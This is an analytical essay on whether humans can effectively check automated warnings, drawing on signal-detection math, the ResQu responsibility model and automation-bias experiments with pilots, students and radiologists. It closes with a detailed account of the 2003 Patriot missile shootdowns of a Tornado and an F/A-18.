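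Even an ideal human may add little to a more accurate machine. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best possible performance of a human who receives a yes-or-no alarm and has separate evidence. If both have a *d′* of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. But if the machine has a *d′* of 2 and the human a *d′* of 1, together they reach only 2.06, which raises the share of correct answers from 84 percent for the machine alone to 85 percent. If the machine passed on its full reading, the limit would be √(2² + 1²), or 2.24. Officers who see the strength of a signal, rather than only an alarm, can therefore combine it better with their own evidence.

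The illustrative missile detector, with a 99 percent hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, has a *d′* of about 6.0. A human with a *d′* of 1 could raise this to at most 6.1.

These figures assume that the human and the machine make independent errors. If their readings follow normal distributions and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the best combined sensitivity is

√[(*d*<sub>A</sub>² + *d*<sub>H</sub>² − 2*ρd*<sub>A</sub>*d*<sub>H</sub>) / (1 − *ρ*²)],

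where *d*<sub>A</sub> is the machine's sensitivity and *d*<sub>H</sub> the human's. With sensitivities of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the result is exactly 2, so the human adds nothing. The human's reading is then just a noisier copy of the machine's. An officer who looks at a track that the software has already processed may be close to this position. In an experiment by Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, the combined sensitivity of human and alarm fell as the information they monitored overlapped more.

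People also change how they respond to an alarm as they learn its faults. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots do a steering task while watching a display for possible collisions. When the alert gave four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied with it less readily but judged conflicts more accurately. The researchers had predicted that distrustful pilots would respond later, when the aircraft's paths would be clearer. Distrust may therefore help people contribute more when they have time to wait for better data, but a president facing a short deadline may not have that time.

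### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much of a joint outcome comes from the human. By "responsibility" they mean a causal contribution, which is different from blame. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If a variable *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

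*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. The human's responsibility for the action *Z* that the human and machine finally carry out is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*<sub>m</sub>, *Y*<sub>a</sub>, *Y*<sub>s</sub>) / *H*(*Z*).

Here *Y*₁ to *Y*<sub>m</sub> are the machine's measurements of *m* features of the world, *Y*<sub>a</sub> is the set of probabilities that its analysis assigns to the possible situations, and *Y*<sub>s</sub> is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given". The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once everything the machine measured, inferred and selected is known. In the model, this uncertainty is attributed to the human.

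Many warning systems only classify an event and leave the choice of action to a person. If *Y* is the machine's classification and *X* the human's choice, the formula becomes

Resp = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*),

where *H*(*X*, *Y*) is the entropy of the two taken together. Suppose that a machine sorts tracks into missiles and non-missiles, and an officer makes the final judgment on each. Over many tracks, their answers fall as follows:

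| | Officer: missile | Officer: not a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Machine: missile | 45% | 5% |
| Machine: not a missile | 5% | 45% |

The machine and the officer each classify half the tracks as missiles, so *H*(*Y*) and *H*(*X*) are both 1 bit. The four cells of the table give *H*(*X*, *Y*) = 1.469 bits. The officer's responsibility is therefore (1.469 − 1)/1, or about 47 percent, even though the officer disagrees with the machine on only one track in ten.

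The measure gives the same score whether the officer's disagreements are wise or foolish. Suppose the machine is wrong on one track in ten, equally often in each direction. An officer who overruled it on exactly those tracks would make every final judgment correct. An officer who overruled it equally often, but only when it was right, would reduce the share of correct judgments from 90 to 80 percent. Both would score 47 percent. An officer who always follows the machine or always does the opposite scores zero, while one who ignores it and tosses a coin scores 100 percent. The measure describes the human's causal share of the outcome, so it cannot replace the catch rate as a test of effective control. It also does not apply to a leader who would never launch on warning, because *H*(*X*) is then zero and the ratio is undefined.

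*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead assesses an action against an alternative the person could have taken. That is closer to asking whether a leader could have prevented a mistaken launch.

Douer and Meyer's model is still useful for showing how a rational person's share shrinks. In their calculations, it falls below 20 percent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. The share rises if the human and the designers value the outcomes very differently. With a machine three times as sensitive, the human's share would be less than 10 percent if the human and the machine had similar response criteria, but 40 to 50 percent if their criteria differed by more than a factor of ten. A president who feared a mistaken launch far more than the designers did could therefore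 still have a large influence.

A human who takes a larger share in the decision can also make the results worse. In a laboratory test, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to judge whether rectangles came from a longer or a shorter group, with a red or green light as a guide. When the students' own *d′*, a measure of how well they could tell the groups apart, was 1 and the machine's was 2.3, their ideal share in the decision was 12 percent, but they took 46 percent. Their *d′* with the light's help was 2.0, so they would have done better to follow the light every time.

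The ResQu measure is an average over many cases, so it cannot be calculated for a single event. For single events, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) compares the probability of a signal that a person should infer from the machine's information alone, their own observation alone, and both together. In one example, a machine with a *d′* of 2 reports a signal, but a human with a *d′* of 1.5 sees something that looks very much like noise. The probability of a signal is 72 percent based on the machine's report alone, about 1 percent based on the human's observation alone, and about 8 percent based on both. On this measure, the human contributed 79 percent of the information, despite being the weaker detector. A leader or officer who usually adds nothing to a machine could therefore be decisive when they have strong evidence of their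 own.

### Justified reliance

Justified reliance requires only that the machine be more likely to be right than one's own unaided judgment, but researchers often use a more demanding standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, and counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. By that standard, a person who could not detect the machine's errors would over-rely on it each time they followed it and it was wrong, even if following it was their best policy. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that total reliance may be beneficial in an extreme case where the machine is far better than the human. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates losses that occur because people follow advice too often or too rarely from losses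 that occur because they cannot tell one situation from another.

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (2019), Douer, Redlich and Meyer describe a case of justified reliance in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor alert indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month, a faulty sensor on one of the 30 tanks gives a false alert, and the detergent ruins the remaining milk. But true alerts are so common that an alert is right 99.975 percent of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty with 90 percent accuracy. If so, even when an operator thinks a tank still has milk in it, an alert means a 99.8 percent chance that it is empty.

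A needless inspection costs the factory about 750 shekels in lost production, and a mistaken wash costs about 5,040. The operator should therefore always obey the alert, so the operator's responsibility under the ResQu model is zero. The researchers described a mistaken wash to the staff, and the shift supervisor, finance chief and quality manager still held the operator fully responsible.

In the dairy, the operator does best by always obeying the machine, partly because mistakes cost little. On the same figures, an operator who doubts the machine should inspect the tank if a mistaken wash would cost more than about 330,000 shekels. The case for following a machine grows stronger as its record improves, but checking is more worthwhile when a mistake would do more harm.

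Defenders of automated warning can argue that a leader who rationally relies on a good instrument loses nothing. A navigator who trusts a compass still controls the ship, and steers it better than one who guesses. A leader who wants to retaliate only against real attacks will succeed more often with an accurate detector. This is a good objection to treating every reduction in the human's causal share as a loss. The students with the rectangles, for example, would have come closer to their goal by giving up some of their share.

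A leader who always follows the detector, even for good reasons, has a catch rate of zero and so lacks effective control when the detector is wrong. Giving up this control might still be sensible if the leader knew how often the detector was wrong, as the dairy's operators roughly do. The necessary figures are much harder to obtain for nuclear attack.

### Reliability for events that almost never happen

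To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 occasions with no attack and no false alarm. If each track counts as an occasion, American operators see that many in about five months, at the rate of 6,500 a month that Sodders reported. If each day counts as one, the test would take 82 years. To show with the same confidence that the hit rate is at least 99 percent, engineers would need 299 real attacks without a miss. There have been none, so they must rely on test launches and simulations, which may not resemble an attack by an enemy trying to deceive the sensors.

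A detector's false-alarm rate in peacetime may also be a poor guide to its rate in a crisis, when countries might move their forces, hold unusual exercises or jam each other's sensors. In the earlier example, an alarm during a crisis meant a 99 percent chance of attack. If crisis conditions raised the false-alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the same alarm would mean only a 50 percent chance. Even a detector with an excellent record over decades of peace could be this unreliable during a crisis, when a leader is most likely to believe an alarm.

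New software also makes the record harder to use. The ground software accepted at Buckley in September 2025 may be better than the version it replaced, but the old version's record does not establish the new version's error rate. Douer and Meyer's original model assumes that the combined human and machine system stays the same over time, and they note in their 2023 paper that rare malfunctions leave too few past cases for sound statistical reasoning.

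*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that the probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence to estimate them from. A leader can still include this uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose that in a crisis the leader thinks the false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The correct rate is the average, about 1 in 200, which gives a 66 percent chance of attack after an alarm. Averaging the chances of attack under the two rates, 99 and 50 percent, would give about 75 percent. This is too high because an unreliable detector produces more alarms, so the alarm is also evidence that the detector is unreliable.

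This doesn't show that leaders would judge better than the machine. They have no experience of nuclear attack either, and their priors may be only guesses. But relying on the machine is justified only if it is more likely to be right than the unaided human, and neither has a record on nuclear attack to compare. A long record can justify relying on the detector to dismiss everyday false tracks, but it gives much weaker grounds for launching missiles because of an alarm in a crisis.

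## Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

Even a perfectly rational leader might follow a false alarm. The argument's second premise, acceptance, is that in practice people usually accept a wrong output. To find out how often, researchers have secretly arranged for machines to give wrong outputs to pilots, students and radiologists.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. It leads to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is acting on a wrong output despite available contrary evidence, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire message. In missile warning, an example would be ordering a launch on a satellite alarm while the radars showed nothing. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as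 would happen if an operator overlooked a real missile because software had marked its track as doubtful.

Complacency is a related failure, in which people stop watching a machine that has worked well so far. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on the risks of machine learning in medicine, says that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Complacency and automation bias overlap because someone who has stopped looking at the gauges will also miss the evidence against a false alert.

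People can be justified in following a machine's output even when it is wrong. To demonstrate automation bias, an experiment therefore has to give them better evidence than the machine's output and see whether they use it, as the aviation experiments did.

### The false engine fire

The best-known test with professionals used pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens replace most of the old dials. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) described how these pilots handled simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. While they prepared, the experimenters reminded them of five indicators, besides the alerting system, that would show an engine fire. When the alerting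 system falsely reported a fire, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. When they had time to think, they rejected shutting down the engine as a precaution, though that policy might seem sensible because an engine fire can destroy an aircraft.

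Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This weakens the idea that a president can test an automated warning by questioning officers. If asked whether anything besides the alert pointed to an attack, an officer could honestly say yes and be mistaken.

Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25 percent of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically.

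### Students with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a more controlled comparison in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

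The aid gave correct directions on 88 of the session's 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave wrong directions on the other six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events among the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, out of six | 3.9 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses in total, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

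The students with the aid did better overall, giving about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. If errors on those 12 events had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as ordinary errors, the students would have done better without the aid. A better average score is therefore a weak argument for an aid whose rare errors are the most harmful. In missile warning, however, nobody could do the task without instruments, so the practical choice is among ways of presenting their output.

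The students rejected only 35 percent of the wrong directives, even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that its directives were right 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. A student could defend following the aid as a general policy, because it was right more often than students working alone. But the students knew that the gauges and map on the same screen were never wrong, so they could have caught each wrong directive with a glance.

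### Why people follow wrong outputs

The simplest explanation is that people use the machine's output as a shortcut. Mosier and colleagues define automation bias partly as using automated cues in place of a vigilant search for information. Checking takes effort, and when the machine is usually right, checking rarely finds an error.

People may also feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine. Individuals tend to work less hard in a group, which psychologists call social loafing, and people may treat an automated aid as another member of the group. In the 1999 experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66 among 39 students). However, the students reported this after the task, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

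Another proposed mechanism is obedience to authority, since people may regard a computer as cleverer than they are. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt could have the same result: a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that the computer noticed something he missed. Such self-doubt seems a particular danger for a president, who is unlikely to know much about sensors and would join the process late.

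These explanations don't establish whether people fail to look at the contrary evidence or look at it and discount it. Designers could help people who fail to look by putting the evidence in front of them, but a clearer display would do little good for people who discount it.

Skitka tested the two possibilities by giving written scenarios to 200 students in three studies. In the first, a computer reported that one engine of an airliner was on fire, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. The students read how reliable the computer and the gauges were, then chose which engine to shut down. They showed no overall preference for the computer and usually followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in her flight experiments came mainly from a failure to check.

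The conclusion is plausible, but the scenarios made the task easier than it would be in a real emergency. The students had no other work to do and knew the exact reliability of each source, which no leader would know for a nuclear warning. Putting the satellite and radar reports side by side would still prevent a leader from overlooking a disagreement between them, but the leader might not know which report to believe.

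The other two scenarios revealed a different bias, towards taking action. In one, students imagined supervising a nuclear power plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. In just over two-thirds of their choices, they sided with the source that indicated a need to shut down. The preference was stronger when failing to shut down might release radiation. An alarm may therefore persuade people partly because it signals a need for action against a serious danger, whether or not it comes from a machine.

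A missile warning also makes waiting seem dangerous, since a leader who waits may lose the land-based missiles. But launching missiles, unlike shutting down a reactor, is not a cautious act. In the remaining scenario, about a car with possible engine trouble, the preference for stopping disappeared when the driver was in an unsafe neighbourhood. A leader who thought launching was more dangerous than waiting might also be less inclined to launch.

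### Wrong advice in medicine

Doctors use software to read test results, suggest diagnoses and warn of unsafe prescriptions. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review of such aids, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) concluded that most research shows better overall performance with the software, but that researchers often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. This is the same pattern as in the student experiment.

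The new errors can harm patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about using language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of electrocardiograms on which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10 percent. The article also cites a study in which erroneous alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

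In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong advice affects specialists. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

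*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Anyone who rated a mammogram incorrectly after a correct suggestion must have rejected it, so the table also shows how often readers rejected good advice. The very experienced readers rejected 18 percent of the correct suggestions and corrected 46 percent of the wrong ones. The inexperienced readers rejected correct suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones (20 percent in each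 case), so they probably could not have filtered the system's advice usefully.

*Augmentation or erosion?* praises the experiment's design but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, because the readers were responding to a simulated system. Thirty percent of the later suggestions were wrong, and readers who noticed this had reason to become more suspicious. The review also raises the concern that language models will worsen automation bias because their answers can sound more certain than they should, though none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

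Studies of automation bias have often lacked a good comparison group. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed studies from medicine and other fields and found that few reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. Without a control group, researchers can't tell whether a wrong answer came from bad advice or a hard case. Skitka's comparison is valuable because the results of the students without the aid show how easy the missed events were to notice.

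### What makes acceptance more or less likely

#### Time pressure

The experiments with students and radiologists did not compare longer deadlines with shorter ones, so they did not test the seemingly obvious idea that people accept more wrong outputs when they have less time. Every student had 10 seconds to respond once a gauge entered its red zone, so the results cannot show how much the time limit contributed to their errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that time limits, workload and stress can make the bias worse or better, but they leave these factors outside the scope of their study.

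If people accept wrong outputs mainly because they do not check them, a shorter deadline should make the problem worse, since checking takes time. This inference is reasonable but still needs a direct test. People can also accept wrong outputs when they have plenty of time. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those who trusted the system had far longer than a few minutes to consider the contrary evidence.

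#### Workload

The evidence on workload is stronger, though mostly indirect. Lyell and Coiera found that automation bias seems to increase with the mental effort a decision requires. Contrary to what most specialists think, they found it even when people had only one task, usually a diagnosis in which the machine's answer was hard to check. So freeing a president from all other duties during an alert would not remove the problem.

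An aid may not free much attention for checking either. In the 1999 experiment, students with an aid did no better at the joystick task than those without one, and they rated the work as equally difficult.

#### Experience

In the mammography experiment, more experienced readers were better at resisting wrong suggestions. Other findings are less consistent. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety publication, cites Goddard's review as evidence that people rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but also that familiarity with a system can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes. Nearly all of the airline pilots accepted the false fire alert, even though they were professionals.

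Experience with the task may have a different effect from experience with the machine. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms can form an independent opinion to compare with the machine's suggestion. Warning officers can gain similar experience with everyday false tracks and test launches, but not with nuclear attacks.

#### Accountability

Knowing that history would judge the decision might give a president a strong incentive to check. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots more answerable for their performance than others and found no significant effect. They then found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

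The second finding is only weak evidence that increasing people's sense of responsibility would make them check more, because it came from a post hoc analysis and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. The test itself suggests that external accountability may not be enough, though a simulator cannot reproduce the responsibility of a real launch decision.

#### A second person and better training

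Skitka also tested whether two people would catch more errors than one. 144 students, working as 48 pairs and 48 individuals, did the same kind of flight task with the same kind of aid, which again gave six wrong directives. Overall, they followed 54 percent of the wrong directives, and having a second person made no significant difference.

If two people had each accepted 54 percent independently, and either could have stopped the other, the crews would have accepted only about 29 percent. But the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A second officer whose only task was to look for contrary evidence might do better.

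The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Students who learned only that they could check the aid followed 64 percent of its wrong directives. Those told that they must check it followed 55 percent, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them, and followed 43 percent, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive had no effect. None of the training reduced omission errors.

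### What happens to 1,000 wrong outputs

Catch rates make these results easier to compare. The table applies each study's rate to 1,000 wrong outputs.

| People and task | Catch rate | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, false engine fire | Close to 0 | Almost none | Almost all |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| Students in the 1999 experiment | 35% | 350 | 650 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 460 | 540 |
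| Students taught about automation bias | 57% | 570 | 430 |
| Clinicians, wrong electrocardiogram reading | 75% | 750 | 250 |

The radiologists' figures are minimums, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion could then choose another wrong category. Catch rates in these studies range from close to zero to about 75 percent. The studies support Acceptance as a claim about what usually happens in many settings, but the last two rows are exceptions. The rates also vary too much for any single number from this research to be applied to a president.

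The average also leaves out large differences between people, which matter a great deal when one person makes the decision. In the 1999 experiment, 23 percent of the students with the aid followed all six wrong directives, and only one student followed none. About a quarter rejected at least four. A president who resembled the most careful students would protect a country much better than the average suggests, but voters do not choose presidents for their performance on this kind of task.

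Even the highest rate in the table would give poor protection against repeated false warnings. If a leader has a catch rate of *c* and each decision is independent, the chance of accepting at least one of *n* false warnings is

1 − *c*<sup>*n*</sup>.

A leader who catches 75 percent of false warnings and receives three of them has a 58 percent chance of accepting at least one. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the leader would have to catch more than 99.6 percent of them. A leader who accepts a warning might still decide to wait rather than launch. The calculation also covers only false warnings that reach the leader, and a good warning system would stop most of them earlier.

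### Differences from a nuclear warning

Two of the rows come from students who took part for course credit and had nothing serious to lose. The pilots had more at stake professionally, but knew their aircraft was a simulator. High stakes could make a leader more careful. The clinicians with the electrocardiograms were treating real patients and had the best catch rate, but they could also examine the heart trace themselves, so the stakes may not explain the difference. Fear could instead make a leader act sooner, as in the reactor scenario.

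Participants in the experiments also saw many outputs in a short time, 100 events for the students and 50 images for the radiologists, which gave them a chance to learn how the machine behaved. Missile-warning crews have a similar chance, because they sort thousands of tracks a month and can often find out later which were false. A president may serve a whole term without receiving an apparent warning of attack. The laboratory results may therefore apply better to the crews than to the president, who would have no recent machine errors to remember.

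Without this feedback, a president who has never seen the system fail may trust it too much. But a president would also find a nuclear attack far more surprising than a student finds a gauge in the red zone, and would have reason to doubt the first report of one. The aids in the experiments were right most of the time, whereas a peacetime alarm of nuclear attack could be wrong more often than right, even from a very accurate detector, as the earlier calculation showed.

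Errors in the flight experiments were unusually easy to catch in one respect, because the contrary evidence was already in the cockpit or on the screen and the students knew it was always right. A leader might have only a second sensor that could also be mistaken, or a report from officers who had seen the same processed data. The US Army's Patriot missile crews faced a similar difficulty in the 2003 Iraq war, with real missiles and very little time.

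## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In each case a computer falsely reported an enemy missile, and soldiers who could have prevented the shot did not. Much of the American evidence is classified, but British and American investigators published enough to reconstruct most of what happened.

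### How a Patriot battery works

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, which is a van where a small crew watches the radar picture. The radar detects and tracks an object, and the computer uses its flight profile and other characteristics to classify it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so one may fly straight at the battery. A symbol on the crew's screen shows the classification.

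Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment helps to distinguish friendly aircraft. The battery transmits a coded question, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. All coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted version, Mode 4. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders can fail.

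John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

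*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes an operator who switches to automatic mode as trading control to the computer. The semi-automatic mode is closer to nuclear launch, which a person must order.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to engage, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space, but not for Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes where tracks are more cluttered and ambiguous. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

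The Army changed its practice in the 1991 Gulf War because crews could not work through each step of a ballistic missile engagement quickly enough. Hawley says the system's apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation* to warn against relying on the automatic mode, but the system's developers and trainers did not take his advice.

### The Tornado

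At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second aircraft of a pair. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the pilot had just started to descend when a Patriot battery began tracking the aircraft. The battery's crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They interrogated the track and received no reply. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men aboard.

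The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many kinds available around the world. A Tornado descending towards its base could satisfy them. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the pilot had descended rapidly from 23,000 feet. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

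Both forms of IFF failed. The battery could interrogate aircraft in Mode 4, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The battery could not use Mode 1 because it had not loaded the codes. The inquiry considered the missing codes a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would presumably not have answered in Mode 1 either.

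The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They did not know that the aircraft was one of a pair. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado's IFF was working. The Cove argues that a fully informed crew would have been more likely to override the computer.

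It is unclear how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, whereas *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds in its review of the Army's human-factors work on the system. Neither explains the figure. The longer one may be counted from when the track appeared, and the shorter one from when the computer finished classifying it.

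The crew themselves decided to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have been a way to check the warning, though a dangerous one if the missile had been real. The deadline for firing came from both the crew's doctrine and the speed of the supposed missile.

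The crew had formal permission to hold their fire, but their screen would have looked almost the same if the warning had been true. The silent transponder seemed to confirm the classification. This evidence came from separate equipment, but it was poor evidence of an attack because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would also have been silent.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. In an MIT presentation, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, Bertuccelli (2004) records that the F-16 fired a missile at the radar and that nobody was hurt. The pilot's side had likewise mistaken the friendly battery for an enemy missile system.

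By then, commanders wanted a second check before a Patriot fired. Hawley reports that units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still choose a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. At the battalion's command post, the tactical director, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired immediately. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

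The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to find the target as it approaches. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found an F/A-18 instead. CBS News reported that the aircraft was on a bombing run near Karbala. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 he described a false missile track and an aircraft that happened to be nearby. If the later account is correct, the crew may never have known that the F/A-18 was in danger, and a working transponder might have made no difference.

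An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and reflected hindsight bias. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation also blamed operators at two Patriot batteries. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told Ricks that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

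The standby procedure added a human step to an automatic process, but the person who took that step misunderstood its effect. Nobody involved appears to have decided to fire at that moment. This failure differs from accepting a false warning, and a leader could make the same mistake with any system in which a preparatory order can trigger an automatic action.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

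Nine of the 11 American Patriot engagements during the war were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were the shootdowns, so 18 percent of engagements were mistakes. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked for Hawley's study because he considered this rate unacceptable.

Eleven engagements are too few to establish a general error rate. If they were independent trials, two errors would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent for the true rate. But they were not really independent, because the crews had the same software and training and fought in the same war, and the first shootdown changed how they operated before the second.

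The chance that the system would fire on any given friendly flight was much lower than this figure. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days of combat. Two shootdowns in that many flights is about one in 20,500. Mistakes made up a large share of engagements because there were so few real targets, with more than 4,500 friendly flights for each enemy missile engaged. With only nine real targets, keeping mistakes below 1 percent of engagements would have required an error rate below about one in 450,000 flights.

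The shootdowns show that crews can accept wrong outputs in combat, but the public record does not show how many false tracks they rejected, so the share of the computer's errors that they caught is unknown. The board estimated that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the computer wrongly classified 100 aircraft as missiles and crews stopped 98 of the engagements, they caught 98 percent of its errors, but if it made only two such errors, they caught none.

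The system's record against Iraqi missiles also counts in its favour. The board concluded that eight of the nine engagements were definite successes and the ninth a probable one, and that the Iraqi missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Another six missiles were left alone because of where they were expected to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. A slower system that avoided both shootdowns might have let through a missile that killed many more people.

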